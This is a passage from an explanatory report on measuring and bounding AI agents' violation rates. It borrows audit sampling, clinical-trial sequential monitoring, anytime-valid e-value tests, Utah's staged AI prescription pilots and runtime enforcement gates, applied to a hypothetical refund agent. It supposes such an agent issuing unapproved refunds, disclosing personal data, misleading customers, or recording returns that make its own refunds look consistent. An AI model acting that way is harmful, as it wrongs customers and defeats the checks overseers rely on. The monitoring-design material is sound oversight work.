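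The way auditors classify controls could also mislead them about agents. The firms in the survey often sample when testing manual controls, but less often when testing automated ones. Conventional software that blocks one payment because it lacks approval will normally block the next for the same reason, so a few well-chosen tests can be enough. An agent is also software, but it may handle two similar refunds differently, so for testing purposes it is closer to a clerk who handles a million tasks a month. An auditor who tested it as an automated control, with one large refund and one small one, would learn very little.

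### Sampling dollars

In the tests above, an unapproved payment of $501 counts as much as one of $50,000. To tell whether the accounts are materially wrong, auditors need a limit on the error in dollars. They commonly use monetary unit sampling (called probability-proportional-to-size sampling in the AICPA's guide), which Christensen and colleagues found to be the dominant method in practice.

Suppose the shop's accounts show refunds of $6 million for a month, and the auditor could tolerate up to $300,000 of this being wrong. The test at 95 percent confidence goes as follows:

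1. The auditor divides $300,000 by 3, the number from the rule of three, to get an interval of $100,000.
2. A random starting point within the first interval, say the 37,000th dollar, gives the first selection. The auditor adds up the refunds in order and marks the one that contains this dollar, then the one that contains the 137,000th dollar, and so on through the list.
3. The auditor checks the refunds that contain the 60 selected dollars.

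A $1,000 refund is ten times as likely to be sampled as a $100 refund, and any refund of $100,000 or more is certain to be sampled. If all the sampled refunds are correct, the upper bound on the overpayment is 3 × $100,000, which equals the tolerable amount.

Now suppose one customer received $400 but was entitled to only $300. A quarter of that refund was wrong, so the auditor assumes the same of the $100,000 interval it represents and projects an error of $25,000. The multiplier for one error is 4.75 instead of 3, so the upper bound rises by 1.75 times the projected error, to about $344,000, and the test fails because of a $100 mistake. Some auditors find this hard to accept, and one firm told Christensen and colleagues that its teams sometimes fail to project an error because it looks small.

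The firms reported confidence levels from 30 to 96 percent for such tests, depending on the other evidence. At 30 percent, the example needs only eight selections. One firm considered 30 percent appropriate when inherent and control risk are low and the auditor's broader comparisons are effective.

Monetary unit sampling suits an agent that handles money because it concentrates checks where the most money is at stake. It works less well for boundary B (no personal data sent to anyone not entitled to it), because a trace contains no figure for the harm a disclosure could do. A one-line message containing a home address may matter more than a page of order numbers. The method also cannot find a payment recorded at zero dollars, since it has no dollar to select.

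### Looking for ten violations in a million records

Some violations are serious enough that the shop would want to see at least one example if any exist, which requires a different calculation from the one for a rate. If the shop checks a random fraction *f* of its records, it misses any particular violation with probability 1 − *f*. If there are *K* violations, and *K* is small compared with the number of records, it misses all of them with probability about (1 − *f*)ᴷ.

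For ten violations, setting (1 − *f*)¹⁰ equal to 0.05 gives 1 − *f* = 0.741, so the shop must check about 26 percent of the records. For a single violation, 1 − *f* must be 0.05, so the shop must check 95 percent.

| Violations among 1,000,000 records | Records to check for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 59 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 100 | 29,500 |
| 10 | 259,000 |
| 2 | 776,000 |
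| 1 | 950,000 |

The first row, the auditors' case, shows how much their method depends on tolerating many deviations. In the last rows, sampling saves almost no checking, so if a program can do the work, the shop might as well run it on every record.

Even then, the result describes a period that is over. If the shop checks all of last month's records with a perfect checker and finds no violation, it knows there were none last month. But those records are only a sample for predicting future months, and the result is still consistent with a rate of up to three violations per million calls. Auditors can usually ignore this difference because their opinion covers accounts for a period that has ended, but the shop mostly wants to know about future months.

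### Where sampling is the wrong method

Under AS 2315, auditors should examine an item individually rather than rely on a sample if they cannot justify any risk of missing an error in it, for example because an error in that item alone could exceed the tolerable amount. All six firms in the survey require or encourage this for large items. For the refund agent, the obvious items to check individually are the 2,000 refunds above $500, which a program can check in seconds. A sample of conversations would still be useful for boundary C (no misleading statement to a customer), where each check takes a person several minutes.

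A sample of recorded items also cannot reveal unrecorded ones, such as debts that a company left out of its accounts. The PCAOB suggests starting from a source that would include the missing items, such as payments made after the end of the year. To find unrecorded sales, the auditor can start from shipping documents. The shop should likewise start from its bank's list of outgoing payments and look for a matching trace and approval for each. If it starts from the agent's own log, it will never find a refund that the log omits. Anthropic's first search for incidents had the same weakness, because it left out some transcripts.

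Sampling is also a poor way to test controls that leave no documents, particularly those that depend on separating duties. If the shop wants to be sure that the agent cannot approve its own refunds, it should inspect the agent's permissions, which would be stronger evidence than a thousand traces in which the agent never tried to approve one.

Checking every item does not remove nonsampling risk, because the procedure may be wrong for the purpose or the auditor may see an error and not recognise it. The AICPA states that no sampling method can measure this risk. For AI agents, planted violations measure at least part of it.

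According to the PCAOB's standard, good planning, supervision and quality control can make nonsampling risk negligible. The formula for audit risk assumes that they have, but the PCAOB's own inspections give some reason to doubt this.

### Checking the whole population

Software has made it practical again to examine every transaction. A program can match each sale with an order, a shipment and a payment, and list the sales that do not match. The PCAOB calls this technology-assisted analysis, and found while overseeing audits that some auditors who used it were breaking PCAOB standards and others were unsure how the standards applied.

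In CAQ (2023), the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, asked the PCAOB to clarify what auditors should do about items identified by their criteria when they apply a procedure to an entire population. In June 2024 the PCAOB amended its standards on audit evidence and on responses to risk. According to Deloitte's *PCAOB Clarifies Requirements Related to Use of Technology-Assisted Analysis* (2024), the amendments apply to fiscal years beginning after December 15, 2025, so for most companies the first accounts affected are those for 2026.

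The amendments leave the choice of software to the auditor. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order approving them, they clarify what counts as a test of details and what auditors must do when such a test identifies items that need further investigation. They also cover procedures that serve more than one purpose. The PCAOB also stresses that auditors must evaluate whether the electronic information they analyse is reliable.

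Suppose a program compares all of the refund agent's refunds for a month with the warehouse's records of returned goods and finds 600 with no matching return. Some will be for parcels lost in the post and some for goods the shop told customers to keep, while others may be violations. Someone still has to find out how many there are of each kind. The refunds that did match are good evidence only if the warehouse records are reliable. If the agent can mark goods as returned, a match may show only that its refunds are consistent with its own entries.

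The list of 600 may be a good way to decide where to look more closely, but it does not test whether the refunds were correct. Even a check of every record covers only the properties that the program compares, so a refund may match a return and still be for the wrong amount or lack an approval.

### How often auditors lack the evidence

PCAOB inspectors review parts of selected completed audits. They put the most serious findings in Part I.A of their reports, which lists audits in which the firm gave its opinion without enough appropriate evidence to support it. The latest figures, in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026), cover 143 firms and parts of 780 audits.

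| Audit firms | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38 percent | 23 percent |
| Big Four in the US | 20 percent | 8 percent |
| Other US firms outside the global networks, inspected yearly | 52 percent | 18 percent |
| Smaller US firms outside the global networks | 53 percent | 32 percent |
| Foreign firms in the global networks | 24 percent | 26 percent |
| Other foreign firms | 76 percent | 58 percent |

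Nearly a quarter of the inspected audits therefore lacked adequate support, even after a large improvement. This does not mean that a quarter of all audits lack it, or that a quarter of accounts are wrong. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) explains why and gives figures for KPMG.

Inspectors found such deficiencies in eight of the 64 KPMG audits they reviewed. They had chosen 48 of the 64 because of signs of higher risk, 12 at random, and four for work on special topics. All eight deficient audits were among the 48, a rate of 17 percent. If the inspectors are good at spotting risk, that rate overstates the rate for KPMG's audits as a whole. None of the 12 random audits was deficient, but that sample is so small that the upper bound on the overall rate is still 22 percent.

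A deficient audit may still have reached the right opinion. The inspectors often cannot tell, because they have the auditor's files and the company's public statements but no direct access to the company's management or books. The PCAOB reports that none of the eight deficient KPMG audits led to a restatement of accounts or a changed opinion on a company's controls, but given the inspectors' limited access, that does not show that the accounts were free of material errors.

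The findings about KPMG also suggest where audits go wrong. The most common problems were failing to identify the controls that mattered, testing the selected controls weakly, and doing too little work on a known risk. In 2025 the inspectors cited the standard on auditing internal control 15 times in these findings and never cited the sampling standard. In the two previous years they cited the internal control standard 66 times and the sampling standard five times. So the main difficulty was nonsampling risk rather than sample size. According to the sampling standard, good management can make nonsampling risk negligible.

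### A better score or a gentler inspector

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the chance that random variation would produce the Big Four's fall from 20 to 8 percent at about 1 in 14,000. That figure doesn't show whether the audits improved or the inspections became more lenient.

*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that EY's deficiency rate fell from 37 percent in 2023 to 28 percent in 2024 and then to 5 percent. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Deloitte's rate also fell to 5 percent, PwC's to 9 percent and KPMG's to 13 percent.

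An article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog gives reasons for scepticism. The SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and required it to reduce staff. The four firms' reports are also dated between May 21 and July 22, 2026, whereas the previous year's were all dated the same day in February. The article suggests that some firms may have persuaded the board or the SEC to remove findings, but acknowledges that this is speculation about a confidential process.

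The other figures do not establish why rates fell. Rates also fell steeply at American firms outside the Big Four, which have less political influence and had not all made EY's investments. That could reflect more lenient inspections in general or better auditing in general. But foreign members of the global networks, whose audits the PCAOB also inspects, did slightly worse than the year before, and more lenient inspections for everyone should have lowered their rate too. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that findings in an international survey of audit regulators have risen since 2022, so the American decline was not part of a worldwide improvement. The PCAOB cautions against comparing years because it inspects a different mix of audits each time, and its chairman says it is still trying to identify the causes.

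The same doubt would apply to an AI developer whose reported violations fell by more than half in a year. Readers would need to know whether the checking had stayed the same. The simplest way to find out would be to give the old and new checkers the same set of traces, including some with known violations. The PCAOB could similarly have a separate team reinspect a random sample of the same audits without seeing the first team's findings.

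### Using audit methods on agent logs

The most useful auditing habit for the shop to borrow is deciding what error rate it can tolerate before it looks at the results. For boundary C, it might decide to tolerate misleading statements in at most 1 percent of conversations. To show that it meets this limit, it needs about 300 randomly chosen conversations without a violation, which a reviewer could read in a few days. Somebody at the shop also has to accept that the limit allows it to mislead up to 2,000 customers a month. If nobody will sign off on that, the shop needs a lower limit and a larger sample.

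For boundary B, the tolerable rate may be so low that no sample of practical size could show that the agent stays within it. An auditor in that position would examine every item. The shop can similarly run a program over every outgoing message, but the program would still miss some disclosures. The shop would do better to restrict which records the agent can open, so that fewer conversations could lead to a disclosure.

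Auditors can tolerate deviations partly because companies can correct their accounts. After PCAOB inspectors reviewed one KPMG audit in 2024, the audited company used a later filing to correct a misstatement. The shop may recover a mistaken refund, but it cannot undo a disclosure. An error rate that is reasonable for a ledger may therefore be far too high for disclosures.

Audit experience is also a poor guide to whether an agent's error is isolated. Auditors who find a misstatement may conclude that it was isolated and not project it to the rest of the population. Christensen and colleagues found that one firm forbids this, while another does it in fewer than half of the cases in which it uses sampling. It can be reasonable if, say, a temporary clerk made the mistake on her last day. But every copy of the refund agent runs on the same model with the same instructions, so whatever led to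 one forbidden refund is likely to lead to others in similar circumstances. Before the shop treats a violation as isolated, it should recreate those circumstances and run the agent many times.

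## Clinical trials: limits fixed in advance and checked as results arrive

Auditors mostly judge a period that has ended. In a clinical trial, patients keep receiving the treatment as evidence accumulates, so researchers want to check the results along the way and stop early if the treatment is harming people. The operator of an agent is in much the same position. But checking repeatedly changes what researchers or operators can conclude from each check.

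### Why repeated looks mislead

Suppose a trial compares a drug with a placebo, an inactive imitation, and the drug has no effect. Statisticians express the difference between the two groups as *z*, the number of standard errors it lies from zero. In a single test at the 5 percent level, they declare an effect if *z* is beyond 1.96 in either direction, which happens by chance 5 percent of the time. If they instead test after each fifth of the patients and stop as soon as *z* is beyond 1.96, the probability of a false result rises to about 14 percent. This is lower than the 23 percent probability of at least one false result in five separate trials, because the five tests share much of their data. With ten tests the probability is about 19 percent, and it approaches 100 percent if testing continues indefinitely as new patients are added.

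The same thing happens to testers who continue until the results look acceptable. Suppose the refund agent breaks a boundary in exactly 0.1 percent of conversations, and the shop wants to show that the rate is lower than that. The shop stops after 3,000 conversations if it has found no violations, or after 4,700 if it has found at most one, and it allows one more violation at each later check, at 6,300, 7,800 and 9,200. The agent has a 5 percent chance of passing each check taken alone, but a 12 percent chance of passing at least one of the five.

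### Stricter limits at each look

*Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* traces the remedies to Abraham Wald, who in 1945 described a test that continues until the evidence clearly favours one of two hypotheses. Manufacturers used it for quality control during the Second World War, but it never became common in medicine, possibly because such a trial might never end. Peter Armitage and later Stuart Pocock proposed instead to require stronger evidence than usual each time the results were checked.

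For five equally spaced looks, these limits on *z* keep the total chance of a false result at 5 percent:

| Look | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Lan-DeMets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 4.56 | 4.88 |
| 2 | 2.41 | 3.23 | 3.36 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 2.63 | 2.68 |
| 4 | 2.41 | 2.28 | 2.29 |
| 5 | 2.41 | 2.04 | 2.03 |

Pocock's limit is the same at every look. O'Brien and Fleming's limit is a constant divided by the square root of the information gathered so far, as described in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs*. With five looks, the limit at look *k* is 2.04 × √(5/*k*). This is very hard to cross at first, when a few patients can change the result substantially, and close to the ordinary 1.96 at the end. A trial that finishes with a *z* of 2.2 has found an effect under O'Brien and Fleming's limits but not under Pocock's.

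In Lan and DeMets's method, researchers decide before the trial starts how much of the 5 percent they may use by the time any given share of the data is in. The version in the table is modelled on O'Brien and Fleming's limits and uses less than 0.1 percentage points by the second look, 0.8 by the third and 2.4 by the fourth. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* points out that, with this method, the looks need not be equally spaced or happen at exactly the planned times.

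Researchers can also set different limits for harm and benefit. *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety* is the protocol for a trial of chloroquine and other drugs. A quarter of the way through the trial, the limit was a *z* of 2.37 for harm and 4.33 for benefit. A false alarm about harm may deprive patients of a useful drug, but missing a real harm means giving a harmful drug to more patients while the trial continues.

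### The data monitoring committee

In many trials, neither the doctors nor the company running the trial knows which patients are receiving the drug, because knowing could affect how they treat patients or judge results. Someone must know in order to compare the groups before the trial ends, so the comparison is made by a data monitoring committee, a panel of experts independent of the trial. According to Hogan Lovells' *How to use a data monitoring committee in clinical trials*, the committee is often the only group that can see the accumulating results with the treatments identified.

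The sponsor, usually the company that makes the drug, convenes the committee, whose main responsibility is to recommend whether to continue, modify or stop the trial (King & Spalding, *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees*, 2024). The sponsor makes the decision. ICH E6(R3), the international standard for good clinical practice adopted in January 2025, gives the committee the same advisory role.

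American regulations require a data monitoring committee only for emergency research on patients who are unable to give consent, according to Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs in the United States, proposed new guidance in *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), but still lists it as a draft that is not in effect, so its 2006 guidance continues to apply.

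Requiring the sponsor to write down the stopping boundary before anyone knows the results makes the committee a stronger safeguard, even though the sponsor appoints it and may overrule it. If the committee then recommends stopping, a sponsor who continues has to explain that choice to regulators. An AI developer could copy this with little effort. Before a launch, it could give a few outsiders access to the violation counts and publish the number at which they will recommend withdrawing the agent, so that nobody under pressure to keep it running decides afterwards what number is too high.

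### RotaShield and the trial of 70,000 infants

Rotavirus is a major cause of severe diarrhoea in young children. On August 31, 1998, the FDA approved RotaShield, a vaccine against it. In 27 earlier trials of rotavirus vaccines, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants and one of 4,633 infants given a placebo had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. According to National Academies Press, the difference was not statistically significant. The manufacturer listed intussusception as a possible side effect, and doctors began to use the vaccine.

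By July 1999, 15 cases of intussusception had been reported among vaccinated infants. CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation* records that the agency then asked doctors to postpone further use of the vaccine. The manufacturer withdrew it in October. In *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, the CDC later estimated that the vaccine caused one or two extra cases per 10,000 infants. The earlier trials had vaccinated about 10,000 infants, so the vaccine would have been expected to cause only one or two extra cases in them, too few to tell apart from chance.

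Merck was already developing another rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, and now had to show that it did not carry the same risk. Heyse, Kuter and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine*, describe the trial, which most of them had helped to run at Merck. It had two rules:

- The monitoring committee could recommend stopping at any time if the lower 95 percent confidence limit on the relative risk rose above 1. The relative risk is the risk with the vaccine divided by the risk with the placebo.
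- To succeed, the trial had to finish with an upper 95 percent limit of 10 or less.

Whenever another panel confirmed a case, the committee learned which group the infant belonged to and marked the case on two charts. One covered the 42 days after any dose. If the first six cases had all been in the vaccine group, they would have crossed the stopping boundary, because a harmless vaccine had only a 1 in 64 chance of producing that result. The other chart compared vaccine cases in the first week with placebo cases over the full 42 days, because RotaShield's cases had come mostly in the first week. Three vaccine cases and no placebo cases would have crossed its boundary.

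The committee checked the results after every case, but Merck deliberately made no correction for these repeated looks, which made the trial easier to stop. In simulations, a trial of a harmless vaccine still had only a 6 percent chance of being stopped, partly because few cases were likely to occur. A vaccine with RotaShield's pattern of risk would have crossed a stopping boundary 85 to 91 percent of the time.

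The second rule determined the size of the trial. Merck expected only about eight cases among 60,000 infants, and those would have to split four and four, or better, to satisfy the rule. If the results fell short, the trial would add infants in groups of 10,000, up to 100,000. It needed one extra group. A conventional fixed-size trial would have needed about 85,000 infants.

*Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human-bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine* (2006) reports that six of 34,035 vaccinated infants and five of 34,003 in the placebo group developed intussusception within 42 days of a dose. Over the first year, the counts were 12 and 15. The reported relative risk for the 42 days was 1.6, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 6.4. This estimate is higher than the simple ratio of six to five because the statisticians adjusted for the points at which the trial could have stopped.

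An upper limit of 6.4 is less reassuring than it may appear. Applied to the placebo group's rate of about 1.5 cases per 10,000 infants, it would allow about eight extra cases per 10,000, more than RotaShield caused. The better evidence is that the trial never crossed its stopping boundaries, as it very probably would have if the vaccine had been as risky as RotaShield.

That evidence would be weak if the trial had missed cases. Staff contacted parents 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose, and parents carried a card showing other doctors whom to call. More than 99.9 percent of the infants completed their safety follow-up, a level of completeness that few operators of AI agents could claim for their logs.

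### A ceiling on heart risk

The FDA used a similar upper limit for diabetes drugs. In 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski pooled trials of the widely used diabetes drug rosiglitazone and found 43 percent higher odds of a heart attack. Most of the trials were designed to measure blood sugar, and each had recorded too few heart attacks to show the increase on its own.

In December 2008 the FDA told companies how much cardiovascular risk they had to rule out for new type 2 diabetes drugs. Before approval, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the relative risk of serious heart problems and strokes had to be below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company generally had to run another trial after approval, while people were already using the drug, to show that it was below 1.3.

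The gap between such a limit and the observed relative risk depends on the number of heart attacks and strokes, not directly on the number of patients. If two equal groups have *d* such events in total, the upper limit is about the observed relative risk times *e* to the power 3.92/√*d*. A trial of a harmless drug needs about 122 events for a 90 percent chance that the upper limit falls below 1.8, and about 611 for the same chance that it falls below 1.3. If 2 percent of patients have an event each year, 611 events take about 30,000 patient-years.

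The large trials that followed found no increase in these events, and some drugs reduced them. However, a trial of saxagliptin found more hospital admissions for heart failure, which the 1.8 and 1.3 limits did not cover. In March 2020 the FDA withdrew the 2008 guidance and proposed a replacement that calls for a broad safety record of at least 4,000 patient-years, with minimum numbers of older patients and of patients with heart or kidney disease. The replacement does not require companies to rule out a particular increase in heart risk.

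Each approach has a weakness that would carry over to AI agents. A ceiling on one harm makes developers measure that harm precisely but may leave others unexamined. A required amount of exposure makes unexpected harms more likely to show up, but it sets no limit on how much of them is acceptable.

### Surveillance after approval

The trials before approval of the newer rotavirus vaccines, including one of 70,000 infants, were too small to detect the increase in intussusception that appeared in later research. *Removing the Age Restrictions for Rotavirus Vaccination* reports that four later studies of RotaTeq and its competitor Rotarix found roughly four to six times the usual risk in the week after the first dose. According to *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine*, studies in several countries found about one to six extra cases per 100,000 infants,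 far below RotaShield's 10 to 20 per 100,000. Health authorities continued to recommend vaccination because RotaTeq had cut hospital and emergency visits for the common types of rotavirus by 94.5 percent in its trial.

When American regulators approved RotaTeq, they asked for further studies. Two of these were to cover about 134,000 infants in total, with a stopping boundary for intussusception. In 2008 Heyse and colleagues wrote that the data so far confirmed the absence of a link. But *Rotavirus vaccine associated with increased risk of intussusception* (Dinh and Bishara, 2014) gives a later estimate for RotaTeq of 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 first doses. At that rate there would be about two extra cases among 134,000 infants, which the two studies were very unlikely to detect.

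Programmes that follow a vaccine for years cannot use a table of limits for five looks, because new data may arrive every week. Many use the maximized sequential probability ratio test, or maxSPRT, which Martin Kulldorff and colleagues adapted from Wald's test. Wald's version needs a specific alternative, such as a tripled risk. The maxSPRT uses whatever increase best fits the data so far. If *c* cases have occurred and *μ* would be normal, with *c* greater than *μ*, the test calculates

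*μ* − *c* + *c* × ln(*c*/*μ*)

and raises an alarm when the result crosses a limit. The limit depends on how long the programme plans to continue, and is often between 3 and 4.

*Risk of intussusception after monovalent rotavirus vaccination* reports six cases within a week of vaccination in a sequential study of 207,955 doses of Rotarix, when historical rates predicted 0.72. The formula gives 7.4, which would be well past the limit. The expected number comes from older records and could be wrong, but even if the normal rate were twice as high, the formula would give 4.0.

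### Tests that are valid whenever they stop

The shop would also like to check its refund agent after every refund, for as long as the agent runs, without choosing an end date. It can do this with a product of likelihood ratios. Suppose the shop tolerates one forbidden refund in 2,000 refunds above $500, which is one a month, and would consider one in 400 a serious problem. Call these rates *p*₀ and *p*₁. The calculation starts at 1, and after each large refund the shop does the following:

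1. If the refund lacked approval, it multiplies the running product by *p*₁/*p*₀, which is 5.
2. If the refund was permitted, it multiplies the product by (1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀), which is about 0.998.
3. If the product has reached 20, it raises an alarm.

When the true rate is *p*₀, the average multiplier is *p*₀ × *p*₁/*p*₀ + (1 − *p*₀) × (1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀), which equals 1. The product therefore behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets, a comparison that *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also uses. Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, shows that the chance that the product *ever* reaches 1/*α* is at most *α*. With a threshold of 20, *α* is 5 percent, so an agent that stays at the tolerated rate has at most a 5 percent chance of setting off the alarm, even if the shop checks after every refund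 for years.

This table shows when the alarm would sound, at 2,000 large refunds a month:

| Forbidden refunds so far | Alarm if they fall within the first | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | – |
| 2 | 110 large refunds | under 2 days |
| 3 | 920 | 2 weeks |
| 4 | 1,720 | 26 days |
| 5 | 2,530 | 38 days |

An agent at the bad rate would make about five forbidden refunds a month, so the alarm would typically take around four weeks.

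The refunds need not be independent. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) explains that the multiplier only has to average no more than 1 at each step, given everything that has happened before. This is useful for an agent whose earlier actions affect its later ones. It also means that a burst of violations can set off the alarm even when the agent's long-run average is tolerable, and most shops would want to know about a burst.

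However, a long clean period slows the alarm. After one clean month the product has fallen to about 0.02, and it would take five forbidden refunds in a row to reach 20. After a clean year it would take 32. If somebody then replaces the language model with a worse one, the alarm may come far too late. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) mentions a remedy called an e-detector, which looks for a change at an unknown time. It keeps starting new products so that old good behaviour doesn't offset new violations, but it limits how often false alarms occur instead of the chance that one ever does. A simpler option is to reset the product whenever the agent changes.

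The threshold of 20 is also somewhat cautious. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that a tester who commits to an end date can often use a lower threshold with the same protection against false alarms, but may lose that protection by continuing past the date.

A silent alarm does not show that the agent is within the limit, because the product can also stay low for lack of data. To support a rate claim, the shop has to reverse the bet, taking the limit of 0.1 percent as *p*₀ and a better rate, such as 0.02 percent, as *p*₁. Each clean trial now raises the product slightly, and each violation divides it by five. The product reaches 20 after about 3,700 clean trials, 5,800 trials with one violation, or 7,800 with two. The earlier figures for a fixed number of trials were 3,000, 4,700 and 6,300. With the extra trials, the shop can stop whenever it likes, and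 an agent at the limit has at most a 5 percent chance of passing instead of 12.

If the shop bets on a rate of zero, the product reaches 20 after 3,000 clean trials, the same number the rule of three requires. The rule of three therefore already allows for repeated looks as long as no violation occurs. A single violation reduces the product to zero permanently.

### Sequential tests on AI agents

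Researchers have begun to apply these tests to AI. *E-valuator* (2025) uses one within a single run of an agent. A separate program, called a verifier, scores each step, and the method calculates how much more likely the scores so far would be in a run that fails than in one that succeeds. When this ratio crosses a threshold, the operator can end the run early. Ville's inequality limits the share of successful runs that the method wrongly flags, but this limit strictly holds only if the ratio is known perfectly. In practice, the ratio has to be estimated from past runs, and a new kind of task could make the estimate wrong.

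*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) derives an upper bound on the risk from kinds of failure that testers have not yet seen. This risk can only fall as testers find more kinds, so the quantity being bounded changes during testing. The bound is valid at every point in the testing, so a developer can check it after each test and stop when it is low enough.

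*Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) describes the same guarantee for monitoring a model in use. The guarantee limits false alarms no matter when or why the monitoring stops, which protects the operator from shutting down a good system. How quickly the monitoring detects a bad system depends on how bad the system is and how many of its violations the checker detects.

### The first irreversible harm

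In the refund example, one forbidden refund multiplies the product by 5, which is not enough to set off the alarm. The shop could lower the rate it tolerates so far that the first violation would set off the alarm, but that violation would already have happened. Merck's trial had the same limitation, because its results could not have crossed a stopping boundary until at least three infants had a blocked bowel.

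This matters most for boundary B, because the shop cannot undo a disclosure. A sequential test can only limit how many people are harmed after the first. The shop can also limit the damage by controlling how many people the system can reach before much evidence is available.

### Utah's AI acne prescriptions

A pilot programme in Utah does this in stages. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began offering adults there prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. An AI system chooses the treatment based on photographs of the face and a questionnaire. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system can select only from treatments approved in advance, all of them applied to the skin.

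ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the three stages. For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. For up to 500 more, the system prescribes directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a doctor reviews a 10 percent sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system has passed to a human. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move to the next stage, the system must agree with the doctors 95 percent of the time and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing.

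These rules have several strengths. Nolla set them before the results came in, and the company can't move to the next stage on its own. The state's application form, *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, also asks applicants how they would return to an earlier stage if results got worse. But the patient numbers are small. If none of the first 100 patients receives a seriously wrong prescription, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate of such prescriptions is about 3 percent. After 500 patients without one, it is 0.6 percent. If the third stage then served 10,000 patients, a rate of 0.6 percent would mean 60 seriously wrong prescriptions, and a 10 percent sample would include about six of them.

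Rarer harms would probably not appear at all. A serious reaction that affects one patient in 5,000 has about an 11 percent chance of occurring among the first 600, so requiring no serious adverse events would usually miss it. RotaShield's trials covered about 17 times as many vaccinated infants and still could not establish its risk.

The requirement of 95 percent agreement is easier to misread. A system that passes with five disagreements in 100 could have a true disagreement rate as high as 10 percent. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the system's recommendations in earlier cases. If the true agreement rate is exactly 96 percent, the system has about a one in five chance of falling below 95 percent in the first 100. The requirement also gives every disagreement the same weight, whether it concerns a choice of face cream on which two doctors might differ or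 a prescription for a drug to which the patient is dangerously allergic.

The company's chief medical adviser told KSL, in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, that the company had also tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. If those cases resembled the patients in the pilot, they provide far more evidence about common errors than the first 100 patients can. Acne creams are also among the safer treatments doctors prescribe, so a bound of 0.6 percent may be tolerable here even though it would not be for heart drugs. The state does not claim that the system is safe. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), is described in its own text as regulatory relief only, without any endorsement, and it forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm caused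 by the system's outputs.

Utah requires more of Legion Health's AI, a riskier service that renews psychiatric prescriptions. PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* reports that doctors must agree with more than 98 percent of its first 250 renewals and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000. The AI could still pass the second stage with nine disagreements, which is consistent with a true disagreement rate of up to about 1.6 percent.

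Agreement rates also depend on which cases the system decides. In Utah's first such pilot, an AI from Doctronic recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and referred the other 28 percent to a doctor, according to TechTarget. Referring difficult cases is sensible, but it also raises the agreement rate for the cases that remain. If the company later adjusted the system to refer fewer cases, the old agreement rate would no longer apply. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) acknowledges that 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board wrote to officials in April 2026 about their concerns with the pilot.

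This bound also suggests a limit on how fast a release can grow. After *n* clean cases, the upper bound on the violation rate is 3/*n*, so a next stage of *m* cases could contain up to 3*m*/*n* violations on average. If each stage doubles the total number of cases, that figure is always three. Starting from 100 conversations, the refund agent would need 11 doublings to reach a total of 200,000, its volume for one month. Going straight from 500 clean conversations to 200,000 could expose customers to 1,200 violations in the first month.

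## Runtime verification: checking and blocking each action

A sequential test can raise an alarm only after something has gone wrong. If a boundary must hold from the first day, the shop has to stop a forbidden action before it takes effect. Runtime verification, a branch of computer science, deals with checking running programs against formal rules, which are precise enough for another program to apply. A runtime monitor is a program that checks a trace against these rules while the system runs, and an enforcement gate is a monitor that can also block an action. A gate can support a never claim, but only for some kinds of rules and only under conditions that somebody has to verify.

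### Rules that a finite trace can break

In 1985 the computer scientists Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider published the standard definition of a safety property. It concerns rules that every possible trace either satisfies or breaks. Such a rule is a safety property if any trace that breaks it does so within a finite number of steps, after which no continuation can satisfy the rule.

Boundary A (no refund above $500 without a recorded approval) is a safety property. Once the agent has paid $620 without approval, the trace breaks the rule whatever happens next. "Every customer who is owed a refund eventually gets one" is not a safety property, because the refund may still arrive however long the customer has waited. Alpern and Schneider called this kind of rule a liveness property, and proved that every rule about single traces is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property.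 Adding a 14-day deadline makes the second rule a safety property, because a trace breaks it once 14 days pass without the refund.

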